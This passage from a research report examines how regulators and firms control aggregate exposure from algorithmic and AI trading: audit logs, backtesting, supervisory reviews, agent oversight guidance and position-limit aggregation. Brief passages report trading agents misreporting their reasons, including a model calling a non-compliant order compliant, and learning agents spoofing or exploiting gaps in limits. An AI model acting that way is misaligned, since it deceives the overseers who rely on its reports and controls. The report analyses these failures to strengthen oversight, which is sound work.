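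The separate log of software changes applies to all algorithmic trading firms, not just the high-frequency ones. It must show what each material change was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. A firm could easily fail to treat a new parameter or limit as a software change, so it makes sense to log those the same way. RTS 6 is stricter with firms that give clients direct electronic access to a market. They must record their clients' orders, the alerts from their monitoring systems and any changes to their order filters.

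The people whose work the log covers shouldn't be able to edit it. Prosecutors allege that the researcher at Two Sigma made further changes to hide earlier ones. One protection is to store with each entry a *hash*, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous hash. Altering an old entry changes every later hash, so an auditor who holds a separate copy of the latest one can detect the change, but can't tell from the hashes whether the original entry was true.

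### Clocks, identifiers and the US audit trail

To reconstruct a breach from several systems, an investigator needs their clocks to be synchronized. The EU's previous rule let high-frequency firms' clocks differ from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) by up to 100 microseconds, according to *Time-stamping and business clocks synchronisation under MiFID II*. Two systems' clocks could therefore be 200 microseconds apart, enough time for the ledger in the purchasing simulation to have processed about 75 orders. Sequence numbers show the order of events within one system regardless of its clock, but they don't help to compare events across systems.

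New EU clock rules replaced the previous ones on March 2, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*. They are part of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025), now numbered 2025/1155. The accuracy required of trading firms still depends on the type of trading. Firms must also document how their clocks follow UTC, identify the exact point at which the system applies a timestamp, and review their compliance at least once a year.

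The point at which a system timestamps an order matters, because it could be when the algorithm generates the order, when the risk check passes or when the message is sent. The new rules require some trading venues to use clocks that can record time in steps of 0.1 microseconds, according to a question and answer published by ESMA (2026). The UK's version of the older rule, *Article 1 Reference time*, also ties clocks to UTC.

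RTS 6 order records identify the algorithm behind the investment decision separately from the one that executed the trade. This would help with the ten algorithms, because several may send orders through the same execution program. But if several people or algorithms share responsibility for an execution, the firm enters only the one primarily responsible. If two forecasting models contributed to an order, the firm needs to name both in its own log.

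US regulators can use a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), to follow orders and trades in US shares and options across brokers and exchanges. Its 2025 budget was about $249 million, according to the SEC. On March 27, 2026, the SEC approved cuts to the database's costs in its *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026). The exchanges and other organisations that run the database may now delete data older than three years, take longer to process data and drop several kinds of reporting, according to regalert.today's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026), which puts the savings at $50 million to $70 million a year.

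More changes may follow, as the SEC has also asked for public comment on the future of the CAT and other audit trails (PolicyRisk, *SEC Approves New Fee Model for Stock Trade Audit Trail*).

If an algorithm gradually shifts into positions with rare, large losses and a loss comes four years later, the three-year period may mean that regulators can no longer find the early orders in the CAT. The CAT also records orders but not the reasoning behind them, so even for recent trades the firm's own log is the better source for model versions, inputs and internal limits.

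### Reasons given by language models

A language-model agent can explain each order in plain English, which makes its records look more informative than those of other algorithms. But the same model generates the explanation, which may sound plausible while leaving out whatever actually led to the order. The *ReguSim* model, for example, described its order as compliant even though it had calculated otherwise.

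Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* reports that firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. A firm can learn more by saving everything the model received and running the decision again than by saving the model's stated reasons, which wouldn't be enough to explain the decision.

One kind of replay feeds the model's saved replies back through the trading system. Nandi and colleagues can reproduce every session exactly this way because they also save the random numbers that drive the simulated market. The replay shows which orders the checks rejected and why. It also shows what would have happened under a different check if the model had sent the same orders. It can't show why the model sent those orders, because the model doesn't run again.

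The second kind runs the model again on the saved inputs, with one of them changed. Suppose an agent bought $3 million of shares and gave a low inflation figure as its reason. The firm runs the decision 20 times under each of three conditions, with these invented results:

| Inputs | Runs in which the agent buys |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 |
| Inflation figure removed | 17 of 20 |
| Firm's remaining capacity raised from $4 million to $20 million | 4 of 20 |

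The inflation figure had almost no effect on the agent's decision to buy. The agent seems to have bought because the firm's shared capacity was running out, perhaps to get its share before the other algorithms did. A reviewer relying on the stated reason would have missed this, and the order itself would have passed every check.

This kind of test has limits. If a news headline in the inputs also mentioned low inflation, removing only the inflation figure would have little effect even if inflation was the real reason. The firm also needs the same model version and settings, which it may be unable to get if an outside company runs the model and has since replaced it. Because the output can vary between runs, a single rerun that gives the same order is weak evidence.

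The log should also separate what the model proposed from what the controls allowed. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) describes software for cryptocurrency trading agents that does this. The software treats the model's output as "untrusted intent", and a separate program allows, limits or blocks each proposed order. The proposal can also list the tools that supplied the model's information, which would help an investigator trace a bad order to a false price or position.

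### Cryptographic proofs of compliance

A firm may want to prove to a regulator or client that it kept to its limits without revealing its trades. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it. Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, propose using such proofs to audit a trading algorithm trained with reinforcement learning.

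In one simulation, an agent has to sell 100,000 shares in one day on two exchanges. It may take up to 10% of each exchange's volume per minute and may not sell too far below the market price. A program called a shield changes any order that would break these rules to the nearest permitted one. Over 100 test days, the shielded agent broke no rules, while an agent without the shield broke them 1.7 times a day. The two agents' average trading costs didn't differ significantly.

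As with the checks in *TradeGauntlet*, the zero breaches follow from the shield's design. When Borjigin and He switched the shield off partway through some runs, the agent's trading soon reached about 20% of a minute's volume in one of them. A firm that logged only the corrected orders wouldn't know how often the agent had tried to exceed the limit.

The proof would work as follows. Let a be the secret list of the agent's trades, m the public market data, and C a program that outputs 1 if the trades satisfy every rule. The firm proves that it knows a list a for which

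C(a, m) = 1

The regulator can verify this almost instantly and learns nothing else about a. But the statement doesn't cover whether a is the complete list of trades. If the firm made 1,000 trades and 10 of them broke a rule, it could leave out those 10 and produce a valid proof for the other 990.

Borjigin and He leave tying the proof to trading data for future work. Without that link, the proof adds little to the firm's word. One remedy is for each exchange to publish a hash of the firm's full trade list, and for the proof to show that the trading data it uses match that hash.

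Even with complete data, the proof wouldn't show that a firm's total exposure stayed within its limit. It covers volume, price and self-trading but leaves out a cap on gross exposure. It also covers only one agent, so ten algorithms could each have a valid proof that they took no more than 10% of the market's volume while together accounting for all of it. A proof for the whole firm would need every algorithm's trades at every exchange and a confirmed opening position. For options, it could show that the firm had applied its risk formula correctly, but not that the formula was right.

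The experiment also doesn't test the cryptography, because Borjigin and He used a mock verifier and generated no real proofs. They estimate that a day's proof would take seconds to a minute. The experiment couldn't test their rule against trading with oneself either, because the agent only sells. Their results list zero violations for a strategy that took about 100% of a minute's volume, ten times the cap, so the violation counts for the comparison strategies aren't reliable.

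*Towards Private On-Chain Algorithmic Trading* (2021) used real proofs in cryptocurrency trading bots that took an average of 48.4 seconds per trade, from start to finish. That figure may be out of date and includes more than the proof itself, but it suggests that such proofs suit an audit after trading better than a check before each order. A firm's own risk staff can already see its trades, so for them a reconciled position count is simpler and reveals more. The proofs would be most useful to outsiders who aren't allowed to see the positions, provided the exchanges vouch for the data.

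## What do supervisors require of a firm, and what have reviews found?

Supervisors require banks to compare the losses their risk models forecast with their actual losses. They also require firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs, monitor them and make named people responsible for them. Supervisors give much less detail on how a firm should add up exposure across its algorithms. A British review in 2025 found adequate checks on orders at all ten trading firms it covered, but unclear ownership and weak testing at some. The evidence comes from rules, guidance, supervisory reviews and surveys, with some illustrative arithmetic.

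### Comparing forecast losses with real ones

In 1996 the Basel Committee began to let banks, with a supervisor's permission, use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they need for trading. A bank using such a model had to hold at least three times its average ten-day 99% VaR. Since a bank could hold less capital by understating its VaR, the Committee also required *backtesting*, in which the bank counts the days in the last 250 on which it lost more than its one-day 99% VaR. An accurate model should produce two or three of these days, called *exceptions*.

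More exceptions mean a higher multiplier. The Committee kept the same zones in its 2019 rules, which apply a lower multiplier to expected shortfall instead of VaR.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
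| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Under the 1996 rules, a bank with an average ten-day VaR of $10 million needed $30 million of capital in the green zone and $40 million in the red zone.

The number of exceptions is a noisy measure of a model's accuracy. An accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more exceptions in a year. A model whose VaR is too low, so that losses exceed it on 2% of days instead of 1%, still has about a 44% chance of staying in the green zone.

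A firm could run the same test on an algorithm with a VaR limit. The algorithm that chose among 100 portfolios in the earlier example carried 1.33 times the permitted risk. If it did so for a year and returns were normally distributed, its losses would exceed VaR on about 4% of days, or roughly ten exceptions. The backtest would probably detect the excess risk.

It would do much worse against an algorithm that sells insurance against rare disasters. If the disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each day, there is a 78% chance that it doesn't happen in 250 days. If it does happen, it counts as one exception, whether the firm loses $20 million or $2 billion.

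### Testing each desk

The 2019 rules replace 99% VaR with 97.5% ES, calculated for a period of market stress. For normally distributed returns the two are almost the same (ES is 2.34 times volatility and VaR is 2.33), but ES is higher when extreme losses are more common. The backtests still use VaR, because counting the days when losses exceeded VaR is much easier than checking an average of rare losses. A bank can therefore pass its backtests even if its ES figure is badly wrong.

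Each desk's permission to calculate capital with a model now depends on its results. A desk loses this permission if it has more than 12 exceptions to its 99% VaR in a year, or more than 30 to its 97.5% VaR, and must then use a standard formula. The allowance is generous enough that a desk whose VaR is a quarter too low, like the algorithm with 1.33 times the permitted risk, would pass about four times in five.

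Each desk also has to pass a *profit-and-loss attribution* test. For each day, the bank takes the positions the desk held at the previous close and calculates their profit or loss twice, once with the risk model and once with the pricing models behind its accounts. To pass outright, the two series must have a rank correlation of at least 0.80 over 250 days, and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions must be no more than 0.09. A desk fails if the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12. A desk with results between these thresholds keeps its model but needs extra capital.

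Suppose an algorithm trades options, and the risk model treats each option as a fixed number of shares. The pricing model also accounts for changes in expected volatility, so the two models' figures diverge on ordinary days and the desk can fail the test without having made a large loss. The test can therefore help detect an optimiser that has found a risk missing from the risk model. But both figures come from models, so the test won't reveal a disaster that neither model includes.

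Desk-level backtests can also reveal errors that cancel out across a bank, such as a VaR that is too low at one desk and too high at another. They could also expose the algorithm that buys $60 million of shares in the morning and sells them before the close. If that algorithm is its own desk, its VaR is zero, because VaR is based on closing positions. The backtest includes profit and loss from trades during the day, so every losing day is an exception. In a bank-wide test, the same losses might never exceed the bank's VaR.

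### When every desk passes

Accurate figures for each desk don't guarantee an accurate total. If a firm assumes a correlation of 0.1 between the ten strategies from earlier, it calculates a total VaR of $10.2 million, but the true figure is $21.1 million if the correlation is 0.8. Each desk's VaR is correct, so each has its two or three exceptions and passes its backtest.

If a firm carried twice its reported risk, the firm-wide backtest would catch it, with about 33 exceptions in 250 days. But the firm would leave the green zone only at the fifth exception, which would come after 38 trading days on average, or nearly two months. Knight Capital's breach lasted 45 minutes, so backtesting can't replace a check on orders.

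Backtesting also checks whether the risk measure is accurate, not whether the desk stayed within its limit. A desk that holds twice its permitted position will pass if its VaR correctly reflects that position.

### Where the new tests apply

The Basel Committee's standards become binding only when governments or regulators adopt them. In 2025, the European Commission postponed the new market-risk rules for a second time, to January 1, 2027. The UK's version is due to start on the same date, except for the part on internal models, which starts on January 1, 2028. US regulators proposed their version in 2023 and hadn't adopted it by the end of 2025. On these timetables, banks in all three places are still using the older, VaR-based rules in December 2026.

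Many specialist trading firms aren't banks, so the new tests may never apply to them. Addleshaw Goddard's *In The Know* (2026) explains that capital rules for the investment firms supervised by the FCA still depend on bank rules as they stood on December 31, 2021. In December 2025 the FCA asked whether those rules suit investment firms, which generally do less damage than banks if they fail, and invited suggestions for other ways to calculate market-risk capital for firms that trade with their own money.

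### Who owns each algorithm and each limit

Rules on algorithmic trading deal more directly with limits. RTS 6 is law, whereas the PRA's *Algorithmic trading* (2018), also known as SS5/18, is a supervisory statement that sets out what the PRA expects of the firms it supervises. It is meant to be read alongside the binding rules, but also covers products outside them, such as currencies bought for immediate delivery.

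The PRA expects every algorithm to have an owner accountable for how the firm uses it and how it performs. A senior manager's written responsibilities should include algorithmic trading, and the board has to understand the most important risk controls. Before a firm approves an algorithm, trading, risk and other control staff must each sign off on the risks in their area, under normal and severe conditions. People who didn't write the code must test it.

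At a minimum, an approved algorithm needs controls on order size, position size, message rate, out-of-date data and exposure to each counterparty. Its kill switch must keep trading stopped until a person restarts it, and the firm should periodically test how fast the switch works.

SS5/18 also calls for two inventories, one of algorithms and one of risk controls. The second could reveal a gap between local and aggregate limits before anything goes wrong. Here is how two entries might look for the ten algorithms, using some of the required fields and invented answers:

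| Field | $10 million limit on each algorithm | $50 million cap on the firm |
|---|---|---|
| What happens at the limit | The system rejects the order | The risk team gets an alert |
| Location | Order gateway | End-of-day risk report |
| Other controls it depends on | None | Position reports from every desk |
| Who can change it | Head of the desk | Risk committee |
| Owner | Head of share trading | Chief risk officer |

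The two columns together show that the firm's cap can't stop an order. Knight's $2 million limit on the 33 Account had the same defect because it wasn't connected to the router. The PRA wants the inventories to include controls that the firm has set at an exchange, and it wants staff independent of the developers to review the inventories at least once a year.

The passage most relevant to combined exposure covers intraday risk. Risk managers should assess the exposure that algorithmic trading creates when every system works as intended, and keep it within the firm's risk appetite at all times. They should separately assess what could happen if an algorithm or a control fails, including exposures rising above their limits. A firm that planned only for failures would miss the combined exposure from ten algorithms buying on the same signal, because nothing has malfunctioned.

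SS5/18 lets the firm choose the method. It says risk managers should watch for counterparties that use similar strategies, but does not say they should watch for similarity between the firm's own algorithms. A firm would have to infer that from the broader duty to stay within its risk appetite.

### What reviewers found at trading firms and banks

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. Reviewers read each firm's latest self-assessment under RTS 6 and its supporting documents, requested data, and met the firms to discuss particular areas.

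All ten firms reviewed had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server, so an order that failed a check couldn't leave the firm. However, some firms had not clearly documented who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff didn't understand how they worked. If a limit has no clear owner, everyone can easily assume that somebody else has checked whether it still fits the firm's total risk.

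Simulation testing varied more. Some firms chose historical periods of market stress and quickly added new ones as they occurred. Others ran basic tests or covered too few market conditions, and firms that bought algorithms relied on their suppliers' tests. Some firms looked for misconduct mainly after trading rather than during testing. That could matter for learning algorithms, because Byrd found that a profit-seeking agent learned to spoof by itself in a simulated market.

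Compliance departments also varied in quality. At some firms, staff knew the technology well and questioned developers before an algorithm went live, while at others they knew too little to challenge how the algorithms traded.

Most firms had complete lists of their algorithms, and many included each algorithm's objective, meaning its intended behaviour. That description can differ from what a learning algorithm maximises. "Provides liquidity in large US shares" is a reasonable entry for a market maker, but a reviewer would also need the reward formula to see whether it penalises inventory or the firm's total exposure.

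This FCA review created no new requirements. Its finding on pre-trade controls is reassuring about individual orders, which most of the pre-trade limits in RTS 6 cover. The finding is weaker evidence about aggregate limits, because the published findings don't include a test of whether several algorithms could together exceed a firm-wide cap.

More recent findings concern banks. On November 2, 2026, the FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026) listed algorithmic trading controls among the key areas for making firms and markets more resilient. Jakubowski (2026), in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*, reports that the regulator had identified failures that led to undetected gaps in monitoring and unintended trading positions. So unintended positions were still arising at banks four years after Citigroup's error. Such a position may not exceed a limit, though,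 and it can come from a typing mistake as easily as from an optimiser.

European supervisors reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, prompted by the sudden fall in Nordic shares that Citigroup's basket caused in 2022. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built these controls into their trading and risk management, but firms often differed in how they set and governed them, and their approaches weren't always robust.

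### Algorithms that change after approval

A learning algorithm can change after it passes its tests. ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose an algorithm retrains every week and each update makes its typical position 1% larger. If the firm retests only when an update changes the position by 10% or more, no single update triggers a retest, but after a year the typical position is 68% larger. The firm can avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one it tested instead of with last week's.

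ESMA says it would be good practice to consider new tests after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component, changing a limit, or changing the logic of a kill switch. The PRA expects firms not to break a large change into small ones that each get a lighter review.

The ESMA briefing is meant to guide national supervisors when they decide whether a firm meets the binding rules. The briefing itself isn't binding, and firms don't have to "comply or explain", the usual requirement to follow a guideline or give reasons for not doing so. But a firm that disregards it may have to defend its approach during an inspection.

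Neither RTS 6 nor the EU law behind it mentions AI. ESMA therefore applies existing duties to AI, for example by telling supervisors to check how firms deal with it in their annual self-assessments. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it doesn't class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, although the list of such uses is open to review every year. The Act may also require a system that interacts directly with people to disclose that it is AI.

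The briefing also clarifies when a language-model agent falls under the rules on algorithmic trading. An agent that sets an order's price, quantity or timing is engaged in algorithmic trading, so the firm must apply pre-trade controls even if a person approves the order before it goes out. The rules don't apply if the agent only points out an opportunity and a person sets up and executes the trade without an algorithm.

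ESMA holds a trading firm fully responsible for algorithms it buys or outsources, and says the firm must be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. It also expects the staff who independently monitor an algorithm to have no reporting line to its trader, so the head of the trading desk wouldn't qualify.

The briefing says that pre-trade controls should be tight enough to meet the firm's overall risk limits, which is general but is its most useful guidance on combined exposure. Ten algorithms with local limits of $10 million each could reach $100 million together, so those limits wouldn't be tight enough for a $50 million cap unless something else protected the total.

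### Human approval for agents

International guidance on AI agents is newer and less specific to trading. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Its 12 practices include aligning AI use with the firm's risk appetite, assessing the risk of each use, monitoring performance and arranging suitable human oversight. The FSB calls them a menu rather than an international standard, and says that large firms and critical uses may need stricter versions.

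According to TechCentral (2026), the draft also recommended limiting what agents may do and requiring human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size. It suggested that firms could adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees".

CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB dropped that comparison from the final version on October 15. In the new text, the FSB warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It also calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and clear triggers for an agent to seek approval. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they receive new tools or prompts.

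The change makes sense for exposure limits because a firm that expects an agent to be as cautious near a limit as a human trader may leave the limit to the agent's judgement. That judgement failed in the experiments by Heng and by Ma and colleagues.

An approval trigger based on the size of each transaction has the same gap as any other local limit. In the earlier example, ten algorithms took the firm to $100 million in orders of $1 million each. If only orders above $2 million had needed approval, nobody would have seen any of them. If any purchase that took the firm's total past $45 million had needed approval, a person would have seen the 46th order. Approval by a person suits an agent that makes a few decisions a day, but a market maker that updates its prices many times a second needs an automatic check.

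The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, describes the main concern as agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Firms have to work out which of those activities need FCA authorisation.

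Much of the guidance is about consumers, but one part applies equally to a trading desk. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the FCA as expecting firms to understand how much autonomy their systems have and which controls they need "in real time and in stress situations". Senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplies the agent. The guidance carries more weight than the FSB's menu because the FCA can fine firms or ban individuals for breaking the existing rules that the guidance explains.

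The FCA had already published examples of good and poor AI practice in October, again without new rules. Some firms had started using AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA also plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. For a trading agent, a near miss might be a burst of orders that would have exceeded the firm's cap if a check hadn't rejected them. These reports could provide some of the missing evidence on how learning algorithms behave near their limits.

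### How widely firms use agents

AI is common in finance, but there is little survey data on how often it trades without a person's involvement. According to Legal 500, 86% of the 196 firms in a Bank of England and FCA survey published in October 2026 used AI. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The 2024 figure for AI use was 75%, but the mix of firms and the questions changed between the two surveys.

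In a separate survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of respondents in the financial sector were using agents, and more than half of those were still running pilots, according to TechCentral. The two surveys covered different groups, so the gap between 80% and 52% doesn't show that British firms are ahead.

Trading firms have used older kinds of machine learning for longer. The FSB names systematic trading firms and large asset managers as early adopters, for uses including high-frequency trading and volatility forecasting. Banks are more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions, partly because they find its output hard to explain.

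Small investors may give agents more freedom than banks do, now that some brokers accept orders from customers' agents. Developers are also building agents for riskier products. In October 2026, *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* scored 26 options-trading systems on their safeguards, but that count doesn't show how much money the systems trade.

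## Who sees an exposure spread over several accounts or firms?

A firm's controls add up only the positions in its own records. Brokers, exchanges, clearing houses and regulators see more of the market, but each usually sees only what passes through it or what others report to it. A large exposure can therefore build up across several accounts without anyone seeing the total. Separate firms can also hold the same shares, each within its own limits, and then all need to sell at once. The evidence comes from rules, official investigations, a study of historical prices and illustrative arithmetic.

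### What each body can add up

Suppose a hedge fund buys $40 million of one company's shares through each of three brokers, and each broker allows it $50 million in any one company. All three checks pass, but the fund holds $120 million. The fund can add up the three positions itself, but the brokers can't unless it tells them the truth about its other accounts.

| Body | What it can usually add up | What it can miss |
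|---|---|---|
| Broker | A client's positions at that broker | The client's positions at other brokers |
| Exchange | Trading on its own market | Other exchanges and private contracts |
| Clearing house, which guarantees trades between its members | The positions each member clears there | Contracts cleared elsewhere or not at all |
| Regulator | Reports from many brokers and exchanges | Anything outside its reporting rules or its country |

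Anyone adding up positions across accounts also has to decide which accounts belong together. US futures law has a detailed rule for this.

### The US rule on combining accounts

A *position limit* caps how many contracts one trader may hold in a market. It protects the market from excessive speculation, whereas a firm's own exposure limit protects the firm from losses. US federal position limits cover futures on 25 commodities and related contracts, so they wouldn't apply to the ten share-trading algorithms in the running example.

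A trader could defeat a position limit by splitting a position between accounts. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission or CFTC, adopted the current rule against this, 17 CFR 150.4, in December 2016. A trader must add together:

- positions in every account whose trading it controls, directly or indirectly
- positions in every account in which it owns 10% or more
- its share of the positions in any accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies", if it holds or controls positions in more than one of them

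People who trade under an express or implied agreement count as one trader.

The third test has no minimum ownership. Suppose the limit is 2,000 contracts, and an investor owns 8% of each of 30 funds that run copies of one algorithm. Each fund holds 1,000 contracts, so the investor's share is 80 contracts per fund and 2,400 in total. The 10% test would not count any of these holdings, but the third test adds them together, which puts the investor over the limit.

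A parent company can keep its positions separate from those of a company it partly owns if the two trade independently. Neither is allowed to know the other's trading decisions, and they must use "separately developed and independent trading systems". They also can't share employees who control trading, or let those employees see the other company's trades through a risk system.

These conditions make it harder, though not impossible, for the parent to monitor its total exposure. The CFTC lets risk staff at affiliated companies share positions in real time for purposes such as enforcing credit limits, provided the information doesn't reach people who make speculative trading decisions. A shared ledger could weaken this separation. If it rejects one company's order because the other has used up the capacity, the rejection reveals something about the other's position, which a learning algorithm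 could use.

### Two copies of one algorithm

Suppose two accounts run copies of the same algorithm and each holds 1,200 contracts, against the limit of 2,000. Who sees the combined exposure depends on who owns and controls the accounts.

| Arrangement | Does the rule combine the positions? |
|---|---|
| One firm trades both accounts | Yes, even if the accounts have different owners |
| A firm trades one account and owns 30% of the company that trades the other | Yes, unless the two qualify as independent, which is hard to show if they run the same algorithm |
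| An investor owns 5% of each account and controls neither | Yes, but only the investor's 60 contracts in each |
| Two unrelated firms license the algorithm and make their own trading decisions | Probably not |
| Two unrelated firms license the algorithm, and the vendor decides how much both trade | Probably, with the vendor as the trader in control |

The last two cases can be hard to tell apart. The vendor might send both firms an update that doubles their positions, and each firm could refuse it, but neither ever does. The rule covers indirect control but doesn't specify whether this arrangement counts. If the vendor doesn't control the trading, the test for identical strategies doesn't help, because each firm holds only one of the two accounts.

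The remaining possibility is an implied agreement. When the CFTC was writing the rule, the campaign group Better Markets argued that traders who follow a common programmed strategy in commodity indexes should be treated as having one. The CFTC didn't include that in the rule. Two firms that buy the same software without knowing about each other would be a weaker case for finding such an agreement.

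The rule also leaves "substantially identical" undefined, although several commenters asked for guidance. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, argued that strategies shouldn't count as substantially identical if they don't necessarily lead to the same trades. On that view, two copies of a model might stop counting once each owner retrains its copy on different data, even if both still buy on the same news.

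In practice, the test for identical strategies is mostly unenforced. According to the CFTC's *Extension of No-Action Relief from Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* (2022), its staff won't recommend enforcement unless a trader uses such accounts to "willfully circumvent" the limits. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) reports that staff have extended this policy until a new rule takes effect. The policy was still in place in April 2026, when the CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026) noted that firms don't submit the reports set out in the existing rule.

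Willfulness is a poor test for learning algorithms, which can find a profitable way around a limit without anyone intending it. The FIA's *Little News is Good News* (2026) explains that exceeding a position limit is a strict-liability offence, so intent doesn't matter once positions have been combined. In a 2024 case, a commodity firm paid $1.5 million after exceeding a limit of 2,000 natural-gas contracts. The CFTC also found that the firm had no adequate early-warning system.

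### India's random checks during the day

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) recently began checking index-option positions during the day as well as at the close. SEBI's *Intraday Monitoring of Position Limits for Index Derivatives* (2025) required exchanges to take at least four random snapshots a day from April 1, 2025, at first without penalties. That September, its *Framework for Intraday Position Limits Monitoring for Equity Index Derivatives* (2025) added specific limits. The amounts below are in crore rupees (one crore is 10 million).

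| Rule or proposal | Net limit | Gross limit on each side |
|---|---|---|
| End of day, set in May 2025 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| During the day, proposed in February 2025 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| During the day, from October 1, 2025 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

SEBI's stated reason was that certain traders had built "outsized" positions on option expiry days, putting market integrity at risk. It set the intraday net limit well above the closing one so that market makers could keep trading. A trader at the full 5,000 crore, or roughly $570 million, must cut the position by 70% before the close. One of the four snapshots must fall in the last 45 minutes of trading, when activity is heaviest.

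The limits count each option as the amount of index futures with the same sensitivity to the index. The National Stock Exchange of India's *Standard Operating Procedure for Future Equivalent (FutEq)/(Delta) Intraday Position Limits Monitoring* (2025) gives the example of a trader who is 6,163 crore long and 675 crore short. Both positions are within the gross limit, but the net position of 5,488 crore breaches the net limit.

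If a snapshot finds a breach, the exchange takes another 15 minutes later and drops the matter if the position is back within the limit. This follow-up, which doesn't apply in the last 45 minutes of trading, exists because a market move can push a trader over the limit without a new trade. But it also makes short breaches hard to catch. Suppose an algorithm exceeds the limit for 30 minutes in the morning, and three snapshots fall at random times before the final 45 minutes. The chance that at least one finds the breach is about 25%, and the chance that a follow-up also finds it is 13%. Before the final 45 minutes, an algorithm that sold enough to return within the limit in under 15 minutes would never have a confirmed breach.

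Randomly timed snapshots are more likely to catch repeated behaviour. An algorithm that did the same thing on 20 days would have about a 94% chance of at least one confirmed breach. The exchange also requires traders to stay within the limits at all times, and uses the snapshots only to check that they do.

An optimiser could exploit a weakness in the formula. The exchange uses the previous day's volatility so that traders can calculate their own positions. With one day left, an option to buy the index at 1% above its current level behaves like about 3% of a futures contract if annual volatility is 10%, and about 27% if it is 30%. If volatility jumped from 10% to 30% overnight, the limit would count only about a ninth of the option's real exposure, and a trader could work out in advance which options the formula would understate the most.

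The checks also do not cover a trader's whole exposure. The limits apply separately to each index, although Indian share indexes tend to move together. The exchange identifies breaches by tax number, so two companies in one group with different numbers would appear as two traders. SEBI's approach to currencies is broader. The Tribune's *SEBI allows investors, FPIs to trade up to USD 5 million* (2026) describes a single limit across all rupee pairs and all exchanges, above which traders must meet further conditions.

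Brokers have had a separate limit, measured by notional value, on their own and their clients' combined positions. In December 2025, SEBI's *Review of existing position limits for Trading Members in Equity Derivatives Segment* proposed measuring options under this limit the same way as under client limits, so that brokers could add up the same figures for both.

SEBI doesn't appear to have revised the intraday limits since, but more rules may follow. In October 2026, a SEBI board member said that "some guardrails may be required" for expiry days (Business Standard, *Derivatives trading may need more guardrails, says Sebi's KVR Murty*, 2026).

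### Archegos and its brokers

The collapse of Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 shows what can happen when several brokers each see part of a position. Archegos was a private firm that invested the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang. People rather than algorithms chose its positions, and people at the banks decided how much to lend it.

Archegos used *total return swaps*, contracts in which a bank pays the client any gain on a share and collects any loss. The bank usually buys the share to protect itself, so the client can profit from a large holding without appearing as its owner. Archegos held swaps on many of the same shares with several *prime brokers*, the banks that lend to hedge funds and handle their trades.

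The most detailed public account is the report that Credit Suisse commissioned from the law firm Paul, Weiss and published in July 2021. On March 25, Archegos told its brokers on a joint call that it had about $120 billion of gross exposure, $70 billion long and $50 billion short, and $9 billion to $10 billion of its own capital. Just over $20 billion of that exposure was with Credit Suisse. A 15% fall in the long positions would have wiped out $10 billion of capital unless the short positions gained. As the banks sold the shares they had bought as protection, prices fell further. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, and the banks together lost more than $10 billion.

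The missing total explains only part of this loss. In 2020, Credit Suisse's own estimate of what it could lose if Archegos defaulted rose to about ten times the bank's limit of $20 million, but the bank didn't make Archegos cut its positions. The report blamed a failure of management and controls and found no fraud by the bank's staff. In July 2023, the PRA fined Credit Suisse £87 million and criticised its culture for failing to balance risk against commercial reward. The US Federal Reserve fined the bank $268.5 million the same month.

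The banks also couldn't rely on Archegos to tell them its total holdings. In 2024 a New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in a case that included false statements to the banks about those holdings. A broker that doesn't know a client's total position can still protect itself by demanding more collateral when the part it can see is large relative to the share's normal trading volume. Such a position is hard to sell even if no other broker has one.

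### When every firm is within its limits

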